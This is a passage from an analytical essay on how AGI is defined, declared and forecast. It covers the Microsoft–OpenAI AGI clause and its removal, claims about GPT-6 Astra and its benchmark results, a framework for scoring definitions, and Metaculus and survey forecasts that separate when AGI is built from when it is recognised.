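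*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects that the future Narayanan describes seems to contain AGI already, because company heads in it could hand most of their big decisions to AI advisers. Narayanan could accept this, since he and Kapoor deny only that reaching AGI would have sudden effects. But they go too far in saying that a declaration of AGI has no consequences for business, because companies can attach consequences to it by contract, as Microsoft and OpenAI did.

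Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the term "AGI" creates an illusion of agreement, so researchers do not notice that they want different things. They say the term also makes claims harder to refute, and lets developers put off deciding what a system is for by saying that it will be able to do anything. They want researchers to pursue several specific goals and to treat disagreement about AGI as a sign of conflicting values.

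A precise threshold would resolve part of this. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues credit DeepMind's 2023 paper on levels with discussing the disagreements openly. But precision does not make a goal worth pursuing, and they are wary even of Chollet's puzzles because publicity encourages developers to chase the top score. Their argument is persuasive about how to choose research goals, but it does not settle whether a system has met a given definition, because a system could meet a definition even if doing so was a poor goal.

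### A line like the age of adulthood

An arbitrary line can still be useful. Most countries treat people as adults at 18, although people mature gradually and some 16-year-olds are more responsible than some 30-year-olds. The law sets an age because a bank needs to know whether a customer can sign a contract and cannot assess everyone's character.

The *Nature* article's point that exact thresholds are arbitrary is therefore not a reason to reject them. Neither is Feser's argument, since a convention about what systems can do implies nothing about what they understand. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument does apply, because a threshold is only worth setting if something useful depends on it.

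The age of adulthood works well as a threshold for reasons that do not yet apply to AGI. A birth certificate proves a person's age, and nobody can train to turn 18 early. An AI model's test score can change greatly with the harness, and its developer can train it for the test. Legislatures also have the authority to set the age of adulthood, and a mature 17-year-old who falls below it only has to wait a year. People know from long experience how age relates to maturity, but nobody has that kind of experience with machines.

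AI thresholds could vary by purpose, as legal age limits do. An American can vote at 18 but has to wait until 21 to buy alcohol, because the two decisions carry different risks. Similarly, an employer might want to know whether a system can do a certain job without supervision, and a government might want to know whether it can carry out a cyberattack. Each could choose its own threshold and change it as evidence came in.

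People who want to keep the word AGI can define it by convention, as long as they publish the tasks, the reference group and the pass mark before testing a system. The claim "this system is AGI" would then be true or false under that definition, but it would not show that people who use the word differently are wrong.

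## Who declares that AGI has been reached

For almost seven years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI tied large commercial consequences to a decision about whether AGI had been reached. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to its technology. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's rights therefore did not extend to AGI, and someone had to decide when OpenAI had reached it. This part of the deal became known as the AGI clause.

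### The board's power

The 36-page contract became public as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's definition is the same but in the plural, so a collection of specialised programs might meet it but would fail the contract's.

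OpenAI's definition of AGI has no task list, pass mark or test conditions. *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a commentary in The Daily Star, calls the clause neither concrete nor easily observable. In 2023 VentureBeat reported that the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI would decide when the company had reached AGI. Any system they recognised as AGI would fall outside Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms.

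Three of the six directors were OpenAI's chief executive, president and chief scientist. Suzy Fulton, a lawyer who advises technology companies, told VentureBeat that the decision belonged to the nonprofit's board because its duty was to humanity, not to investors. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thought it unusual for a board to decide something so specific, but saw no legal obstacle. He did foresee a "big dispute" if the nonprofit's mission conflicted with Microsoft's interest in profit.

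On paper this arrangement favoured OpenAI, which could decide on its own to cut off its largest investor. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it helped to vet possible new directors after the board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman discussed the candidates with Microsoft's executives by text message. Court filings described by GeekWire show that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, answered "No" to one name, and his chief technology officer answered "Strong strong no" to another. Microsoft had the most to lose if the board declared AGI, but its executives were trying to end a crisis over Altman's job, not to protect the licence.

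### A test in dollars

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected the successive wordings of the clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. One comes from a December 2024 report in The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

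The figure reportedly came from the caps that OpenAI's for-profit arm then placed on its investors' returns. So the test was whether OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay the earliest investors their maximum returns. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that the caps were so high as to be almost meaningless.

A profit test is easier to apply than "most economically valuable work", but it does not measure how general a system is. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular product with a narrow use, and a general system that its makers gave away would earn nothing. The reported wording also requires only the ability to generate the profits, so OpenAI might have tried to meet it with a forecast. It is unclear who would have judged whether the forecast was sound.

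Microsoft gained from this version, since OpenAI could no longer end the licence just by calling a new model AGI. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* concluded that OpenAI was, if anything, more stuck with Microsoft than Microsoft was with OpenAI.

### The expert panel

The argument continued despite the profit test. According to press reports summarised by OODA Loop, Altman and other OpenAI executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Nadella doubted that anyone could reach such a benchmark. Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

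OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent to restructure its for-profit arm, because the 2019 investment gave Microsoft approval rights over major decisions. In June 2025 The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft was withholding its approval in order to get rid of the clause. OpenAI stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it did not complete the conversion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*.

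On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2025) jointly announced an agreement under which OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would verify the declaration. Until then, OpenAI alone could decide whether AGI had been reached (Fortune, 2025).

The announcement does not name the panel's members, and it includes no method for choosing them and no test for them to apply. If the panel had to apply the contract's definition, it would first have needed to settle whether "most" work meant most jobs, hours or wages, and its independence would not have helped with that. In commercial arbitration, each side often picks one arbitrator and those two pick a third. This produces a fair panel, but the panel still needs a contract clear enough to apply.

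The panel was also limited to verifying declarations that OpenAI made. It could reject a false claim of AGI, but if OpenAI had built AGI and kept quiet, or failed to notice, this process would not have detected it.

Under the October terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft were to stop once the panel verified AGI. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives those payments as 20% of revenue. If OpenAI's revenue were $50 billion a year, a verdict one year earlier would save it $10 billion.

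Under the October deal, Microsoft's licence ran through 2032 and covered models built after AGI, so a declaration could no longer cut it off from the technology. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself, alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so, the deal limited the computing power behind its models until AGI was declared. A declaration would have lifted those limits, apparently even before the panel had ruled. OpenAI got its restructuring and kept the prospect of ending the payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights.

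### The clause goes

On 27 February 2026, the two companies stated that their contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April, they replaced the terms that depended on that definition.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | through 2032, exclusive until AGI | through 2032, not exclusive |
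| Cloud sales of OpenAI's products | Azure had exclusive rights to API products until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | any cloud provider |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | until the panel verified AGI | through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | not mentioned |

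(An API is the connection through which other companies' software uses a model.)

In April, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both announced that the payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison interprets the phrase to mean that the clause has ended, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. But Aguilera Briones notes that the public documents do not show whether the panel keeps any function.

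The clause appears to have ended, and although this is an inference, it is a strong one. The licence and the payments now run to fixed dates and the exclusive rights are over, so a verdict on AGI would change almost nothing. Only the status of the research rights remains unclear. Anyone who still names the panel as the body that will rule on AGI is relying on the October 2025 terms.

Under the April terms, nobody decides whether AGI has been reached, and there is no test for it. OpenAI can now sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft kept its licence and its payments from OpenAI, which no longer depend on how good the models get. It also stopped paying OpenAI a share, reportedly 20%, of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models. Each company gave up the chance of a large gain from a favourable decision on AGI in exchange for certainty.

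The talks reportedly began because OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might breach their existing contract. The two companies may also have found AGI unworkable as a contract term, even with good lawyers and full access to the models, but they have not said so.

Musk's court case against OpenAI did not settle the meaning of AGI either. He accused the company of betraying its mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, but The Information described AGI as ever-present in the trial and hardly ever discussed directly. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that this was not a technical case. The jury had to consider whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, which it could do without deciding what AGI was or when it might arrive.

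### "I do think we're there"

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra about four months after the clause was removed, so claiming that the model was AGI had no consequences for the company under its published terms with Microsoft. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the release as the beginning of "the AGI era". He said that people might look back on this period as the time when AGI was created, potentially with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, then said "AGI has arrived". He had made a similar claim in March.

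Brockman also said that OpenAI had once expected a well-defined moment that everyone would recognise. The original clause makes most sense if OpenAI expected such a moment, because a licence that ends at AGI needs an end date. But in February 2023 OpenAI had already written that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". It reportedly agreed to the $100 billion test the same year. Perhaps the company no longer expected an obvious moment and wanted to use a number instead.

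Brockman was giving a personal opinion. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration by OpenAI would have gone to the panel, but presumably not a remark in an interview.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing an undefined question about intelligence with a test that people could run. He also agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman's claim about AGI nor Huang's specified a definition, a test or a threshold, so nobody can check whether the two men are right or whether they mean the same thing.

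The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test he had already published with Miles Brundage. It lists ten tasks, of which a system should complete at least eight. This was better than another opinion because Marcus had set the pass mark before Astra existed. Among other sceptics, Mike Knoop of ARC Prize thought the evidence was still lacking, and Ben Goertzel thought Astra lacked a creative spark. All three declined to call Astra AGI, but their standards differ, so a future model could easily satisfy one of them and not the others.

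Both men who made the claims also had something to sell. Nvidia sells more chips when companies believe that AI can do more, and Brockman was promoting a new product. The sceptics have less money at stake, but they do have reputations to protect. These interests are a reason to want the verdict from somebody else, though they don't show who is right.

### Astra against the older tests

The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on AGI, published a comparison of Astra with tests and frameworks that researchers had proposed. It used these because Huang and Brockman had not named a test. The comparison appeared on 10 September 2026, a week after the launch.

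The best independent evidence was ARC Prize's evaluation on ARC-AGI-3, where Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness. The society also listed results from other benchmarks, most of them reported by OpenAI:

| Benchmark | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (working through a command line) | 57.9% |
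| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

These figures do not compare Astra with people, so they cannot show whether it has reached a human level. A skilled worker might score well above or well below 41.4% on the same tasks. The figures do show that Astra was much closer to the top of some scales than others.

For some of the classic proposals, including Turing's imitation game, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. GPT-4.5 passed the imitation game, but its success depended heavily on instructions to seem human, so Astra, though newer, would have to be tested rather than assumed to pass.

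Earlier models also supply the evidence for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to originate something that its designers cannot explain from its design. I doubt this test is much use for language models. Their designers cannot trace most outputs in any detail, including the bad ones, so a model might pass just because it is opaque.

Astra had not been directly evaluated on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The society describes evaluations in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. None of these involves physical tasks, so they provide no evidence on the coffee test. The robot college student test requires a degree, which Astra could not have earned within a week of its launch. These gaps are not failures, and the coffee test is irrelevant under a definition that covers only mental tasks. But anyone who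 says Astra is AGI under a definition that includes such tests is guessing that it would pass them.

The society's most useful point is that OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, even if correct, is evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than what Astra can discover. The problem is a famous open question about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. OpenAI disclosed the solution within days of the two claims, saying that a more capable internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The proof still awaited independent scrutiny when the society wrote.

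Suppose a company has three systems, and each fails a different one of three tests but passes the other two. The company could truthfully announce that its AI had passed all three tests, although no single system had. Generality concerns the range of one system, so the combined successes of several don't show that any of them is general.

A company might reply that it can put all three behind one interface, with software that sends each task to the right one. It seems fair that testers could then treat the product as a single system, but they would have to test it as a whole, because the software might send tasks to the wrong one and some tasks need two of the abilities at once.

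### Judging the definition first

The Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI (DAF-AGI), which Aguilera Briones published in 2026, comes at the problem from the other end. It does not say whether a system is AGI. It rates definitions by how well they would let independent judges reach a verdict, using five criteria:

- *Testability*: can people turn the definition into a test whose result competent judges would accept?
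- *Generality*: does it require breadth across fields fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for?
- *Autonomy*: does it state whether the system must act on its own initiative?
- *Comparison*: is it precise about the people or standard that the system must match?
- *Stability*: does the same rule give comparable results over time, with any changes recorded and applied only to later systems?

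A definition does well on the third criterion if it states clearly whether it requires autonomy, so "answering prompts is enough" would score high. Aguilera Briones scores each criterion as low, partial or high and does not add up the scores, because a total would hide the differences between them.

| Definition | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
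| Beats people at cognitive tasks | partial | low | low | low | low |
| OpenAI's Charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial |
| DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* | partial | high | high | partial | partial |
| *A Definition of AGI* | high | high | partial | high | partial |
| Chollet's learning efficiency | high | high | partial | high | partial |

Nobody published the definition in the first row in exactly that form. Aguilera Briones put it together from common statements, and did the same with the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. This claim could be certified only under the definition with the worst scores in the table.

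The claim is persuasive because it uses the same comparison as *A Definition of AGI*, a well-educated adult. But *A Definition of AGI* requires a match in all ten of its areas of ability, while someone making the claim can choose the tasks. A defender can answer that requiring all ten areas is too strict and that doing most of an educated adult's paid work should be enough. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument about which definition to use, as long as people make it openly.

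At least one of the verdicts rests partly on outdated evidence. The claim was not confirmed under Chollet's definition, partly because scores in the 2025 ARC competition were low. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make that reason out of date, though they would not settle the matter.

The larger weakness is that one person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave all 25 scores. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and says that nobody has yet tested whether other people would give the same scores. There is reason to think they would not. *A Definition of AGI* gets "high" for testability, although two graders can reach different totals for the same model. Chollet's definition also gets "high", but that score reflects the ARC puzzles, since the definition itself has no pass mark. If a second scorer marked both as partial, no definition in the table would be fully testable. That would support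 the general argument that current definitions are not ready for public verdicts, but it would also show that the individual scores are not very reliable.

### Who wrote the test, and who marks it

The second half of DAF-AGI audits the people behind a definition. It records who wrote the definition, who stands to gain from a verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. It reports these facts without scoring them. Aguilera Briones insists that an interest in the outcome does not make a definition false.

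Under the original contract, OpenAI had written the definition of AGI, would gain from a declaration and would certify it. The October 2025 panel moved part of the certification outside the company, but the public still could not read the full contract or appeal. The September 2026 claims look worse than either arrangement because there was no written criterion to audit. The two executives made the judgement themselves, and nobody was responsible for checking it.

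Aguilera Briones also applies the audit to DAF-AGI. The framework belongs to a wider research programme on whether states can govern AI by their own standards, and its author would benefit professionally if governments adopted it. One answer offered is that the framework never certifies a system, so its author gains from its use and not from any particular model passing. This is mostly convincing, although a finding that AGI claims are badly defined still helps to promote a framework for examining definitions.

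The research programme explains why the paper pays so much attention to governments. Microsoft could renegotiate the AGI clause because it had signed the contract. A government that copied OpenAI's definition into its own rules would have no part in such negotiations and would have to accept a threshold that others wrote. Aguilera Briones calls such governments definition-takers, and wants them to be able to examine an imported definition, dispute it and refuse later changes.

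There are also good reasons to share definitions. Doing so lets countries compare results and recognise each other's audits, and saves small states from having to write their own. Aguilera Briones agrees that states should often use shared definitions, and objects only to their adopting ones they lack the means to evaluate. Evaluating definitions requires expertise, which costs less than building models but is still scarce. The nineteen countries in one index of AI in Latin America produce about 6.6% of the world's economic output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment.

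## How the definition and the delay in recognition change forecasts

Forecasters, like the lawyers who drafted OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, need a written definition of what will count as the arrival of AGI. Without one, nobody can judge whether a forecast was right. Forecasters call these written conditions resolution criteria, and a forecast of AGI is a forecast of when something will satisfy them.

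The resulting median forecasts span 89 years. In October 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus was September 2027 for "weakly general AI" and November 2030 for the "first general AI system". AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave medians of 2047 for machines that can do every task and 2116 for machines that can do every job. The dates differ partly because people expect different things of the technology and partly because the questions differ.

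### The two Metaculus questions

The easier question is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020). It asks for one system that can do four things a typical college-educated person could easily do. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria. The system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver award
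- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that usually turn on what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as a student at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university admissions test, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

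The harder question uses tasks that at least some humans can do. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a copy of the question on a play-money prediction market, lists these criteria:

- reliably pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine
- control a robot that can assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions
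- score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with its first answer

Both questions exclude a bundle of specialised programs. The system must be integrated enough, for instance, to explain its reasoning on an exam question, or to name objects while it plays the game or builds the car.

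A system must meet all four criteria, so the aggregation rule is the strict one, the minimum. The exam criterion also used to require at least 75% in every subject, but by February 2026 the version in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* required only the 90% average. A system that averaged 92% but got 60% in one subject would fail under the older wording and pass under the newer one. The change may have been reasonable. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked, so a system that knew virology well could have scored below 75%. Still, people who forecast before and after the change answered slightly different questions under the same title.

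| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2050 | about 2070 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

Forecasts for weakly general AI have moved both earlier and later. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a median of January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. January 2026 passed and the question stayed open. The median then moved later, to August 2028, before moving nearly a year earlier between July and October, when GPT-6 Astra launched.

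On 26 October 2026, the middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI ran from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029, so it began a month in the past. This is possible because the question's answer is the day on which somebody first publicly described a qualifying system, however long judges take to decide that it meets the criteria. Forecasters were in effect giving about a 25% chance that a company had already announced a qualifying system and nobody had yet established that it qualified. Some of that 25% may come from people who never updated old forecasts.

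### Criteria met, outdated and untested

Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted on social media in February 2026 that models had met three of the four criteria for weakly general AI, with only Montezuma's Revenge remaining. His count looks generous, and this account of it is second-hand.

The Winograd schemas are the safest of his three successes, because several models have scored above 90% on such puzzles. The SAT score isn't in doubt either, since OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 700 on the mathematics section, and the criterion gives 600 as the 75th percentile for 2016. But the system must also have trained on fewer than ten SAT exams. Past papers are widely available online and outsiders cannot inspect the training data, so a developer would have to show that it had filtered them out, and it has little apparent reason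 to do that for a forecasting question.

Nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019. Metaculus administrators interpret the Loebner silver award as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges. GPT-4.5 passed as human in five-minute chats that were mostly small talk, which is weak evidence that it would pass such a test.

Montezuma's Revenge is the criterion closest to François Chollet's idea of intelligence, because the 100-hour limit makes it a test of learning. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are encouraging but not conclusive, because those games do not test reactions, while Montezuma's Revenge requires the player to time jumps past moving enemies. A language model does have an advantage, since its training data probably includes several guides to the game, which the criterion does not forbid.

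Of the four harder criteria, models have most clearly met the exam criterion, at least as Metaculus now words it. OpenAI reported an average above 90% for its o1 model in 2024. Yet *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields of expertise (MMLU)?* (2020), a companion Metaculus question about the exam alone, was still open in November 2025. Either nobody had got round to resolving it, or o1's result did not meet some detail of its wording.

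Developers mostly report newer programming tests than APPS, so somebody would have to run APPS separately. The AGI Society found no results for Astra on physical tasks or the Turing test, so the model car task and the two-hour conversation remain untested.

A developer can also resolve either question with a "confident credible statement" that its system meets the criteria. Greg Brockman's remark that "we're there" would not be enough, because he didn't claim that Astra could build a model Ferrari or explore 24 rooms of an Atari game. Both questions were still open almost eight weeks after his remark. If people dispute whether a system qualifies as weakly general AI, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice vote on it. A committee of the same kind can resolve the harder question. Its decision would be final, like that of the panel Microsoft and OpenAI planned, but it would have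 published criteria to apply.

*How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* summarises both sets of criteria and warns that people might still disagree about whether a system that passed is AGI. In Manifold's play-money market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a handful of traders put a 76% chance on the harder question being too weak. With so few traders, the number means little. The outcome also depends on one person's opinion, since the market will resolve to no if its creator feels comfortable calling the winning system AGI.

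In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that this weakness probably makes the forecast dates too early, because a resolvable question has to be narrower than the general idea of AGI, and narrower targets are easier to reach. That is plausible for weakly general AI, but criteria can also make a forecast too late. A system that could do every office job but could not assemble a toy car would not resolve the harder question, and neither would one that nobody had tested on APPS.

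### Every task or every job

AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, asks AI researchers about two milestones. One is high-level machine intelligence, which the survey defines as unaided machines accomplishing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other is full automation of labour, the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The medians are the years by which the researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance:

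| Milestone | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts has since reported a median forecast of 2042 for high-level machine intelligence. Aguilera Briones notes that respondents to the 2023 survey also put the chance of such intelligence arriving by 2027 at 10%.

The two medians are hard to reconcile. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers put it 69 years later.

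Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. This would account for a long gap, but the survey question was about capability alone. Its instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption", and its definition concerns what machines could do, whether or not any employer uses them.

The RAND review also describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which used the same name for a much lower standard. A machine that was an average performer in 60% of professions would meet that standard but be far from doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Language models wrote most of the review's text. The researchers who checked it say they had to correct errors such as conflating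 distinct concepts, and they may have missed this instance.

Respondents may have thought about adoption despite the instruction not to, since licences, unions and customers who prefer a person can all slow it. Being asked about individual occupations first may also have led them to give later dates, as in the older survey that Eliezer Yudkowsky cited. The wording may have mattered too, because "every task" may make researchers think of the tasks that models do in the laboratory, while "every occupation" may make them think of surgeons and plumbers. It is unclear from the survey how much each of these contributes.

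Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The two medians are far apart, but both moved earlier in a single year, one by 13 years to 2047 and the other by 48 years to 2116. This suggests that AI researchers came to expect faster progress, though neither date seems reliable enough to plan around.

### Forecasting agreement

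In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, asked when a majority of panellists would agree that AGI exists. The panel can vote at any time, so the question doesn't depend on keeping an old benchmark, such as an Atari game, running. But it also changes the event being forecast, because somebody has to build AGI and then more than half of the panel has to be convinced that it exists.

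Panellists who accept the same definition may still want different evidence. Suppose that out of 100 panellists, 30 are satisfied by benchmark results, 30 wait for a year of trials in ordinary jobs, and 40 wait for effects on employment. The panel reaches a majority when the trials finish. If ten of those waiting for the trials decide to wait for employment data instead, only 50 panellists are satisfied when the trials finish, one short of a majority. The panel might then take ten years longer to recognise the same machine.

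An expert who answers "2040" could expect somebody to build AGI that year and the panel to agree at once. Another could give the same answer but expect AGI in 2032, followed by eight years of argument. The two have very different views of the technology and of how long governments have to prepare. The Institute could tell these views apart by also asking when AGI will first exist, whether or not anyone recognises it at the time.

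### How much a delay can matter

Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance that somebody first builds AGI is 10% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 25% in 2030. The forecaster also sees a 30% chance that people will recognise it immediately, a 40% chance that recognition will take two years, and a 30% chance that it will take longer.

| Year AGI is built | Chance | Chance of recognition by the end of 2030 | Chance of both |
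|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% | 70% | 7% |
| 2029 | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 7.5% |
| Total | 50% | | 19% |

An AGI built in 2028 can be recognised by the end of 2030 even after a two-year delay, but one built in 2029 or 2030 meets that deadline only if people recognise it immediately. The forecaster can therefore give a 50% chance that AGI will exist by the end of 2030 and a 19% chance that people will have recognised it by then. If these figures were reported separately, they could look like the forecasts of an optimist and a sceptic.

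There is an 81% chance that nobody will have recognised AGI by the end of 2030, including a 31% chance that somebody will have built it by then. If 2030 ends without recognition, the forecaster should therefore put the chance that AGI already exists at about 38% (31/81).

Better testing can also raise a forecast of recognition without any progress in AI. If the chance of immediate recognition rises from 30% to 60%, and the chance of a two-year delay falls to 30%, the forecast rises from 19% to 33%. A reader who sees only that forecast might conclude that AGI had become more likely, when testers had just become quicker at recognising it.

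The table leaves out false positives. Suppose that if nobody builds AGI by 2030, there is a 10% chance that people will wrongly agree that it has arrived. This adds five percentage points to the chance that people will believe in 2030 that AGI exists, bringing it to 24%. About a fifth of that 24% comes from false positives, which would count as arrivals if a panel settled the forecasting question by vote.

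Metaculus's rule about dates removes part of the delay. If a company announces a system in 2029 and judges decide in 2031 that it met the criteria, the answer is 2029. A forecast under that rule is closer to the 50% figure, provided that companies announce their systems promptly and somebody eventually tests them. A forecast of a panel's vote is closer to the 19% figure. Treating both as forecasts of when AGI will arrive would make the panel look more sceptical about the technology than it is.

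All the probabilities in this example are invented. The chances of delay are harder to estimate than the chances of building AGI. Forecasters can base estimates of when AGI will be built partly on trends in computing power and test scores, but there is no record of how long people take to recognise an AGI.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people widely use it, and when it measurably affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. Recognition is a separate event that could come at different points in this sequence. A laboratory's staff might recognise AGI before they release it, while outsiders might recognise it only when they see the employment figures.

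### Forecasts that avoid the word

Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, so they could bet on progress towards AGI without agreeing on a definition of it. The tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film, writing a book of Pulitzer Prize quality and making a scientific discovery of Nobel Prize quality.

Requiring success on eight out of ten tasks is more lenient than the Metaculus rule, under which a single failure keeps a question open. But the tasks are harder, and hardly any human could do some of them. The bet is therefore a poor test of human-level ability, but a good way to find out which of the two men predicted the next few years more accurately.

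Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery was as important as it first appeared. If an AI made a discovery in 2027, the judges might not be able to tell whether it was important enough before the bet's deadline. The bet also covers only one date, so Marcus could win it and AGI could still arrive in 2028.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could take over all the programming work at a leading AI company. Such a system might be unable to do most other jobs, but it matters to the group because faster programming could speed up the development of better AI, whether or not anybody calls the system general. The group's later milestone is an AI that at least matches the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task.

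The company should find an automated coder easier to recognise than AGI, because it knows whether it still needs its programmers. But if it kept them to review the code, it would have to judge whether it could manage without them. Outsiders would depend on what the company chose to publish. The group's forecasts also rely on METR's time horizons, which have become hard to measure for the best models.

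Defining an event precisely does not make forecasters agree on its date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* finds that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, such as on FrontierMath. But two people who expect the same scores can still give different dates if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to general ability. Epoch describes this disagreement about benchmarks as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo, and the company Mechanize.

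Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. In one forecasting tournament, skilled generalists and experts still disagreed substantially about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion. Better definitions would remove only the disagreement that comes from people answering different questions.

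### What the RAND review recommends

In the RAND review, Sarma and colleagues treat AGI as a family of related concepts and want readers to check which one a forecast is about. None of the review's eight main recommendations asks forecasters to adopt a common definition. Their evidence that the definition matters comes from wargames RAND ran in 2024, in which participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

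They advise against planning around a single date. They want governments to use forecasts to choose scenarios worth preparing for, as defence planners do, and to decide in advance which observations would make them revise their plans. Their examples include an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a date would change with more investment, and suggest forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones.

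This is sensible advice for a government, which can prepare for an AI that writes software unsupervised even if it hasn't decided whether to call that AI AGI. The advice still requires definitions. "More than half of AI research" needs a unit of measurement, as does "most economically valuable work", and only the companies have the records to measure the share of AI research. "Can complete" needs a success rate. Units and success rates are easier to settle for one kind of work than for everything people do, and a government can settle them before the system exists.

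## How rules can act on capabilities before anyone agrees on AGI

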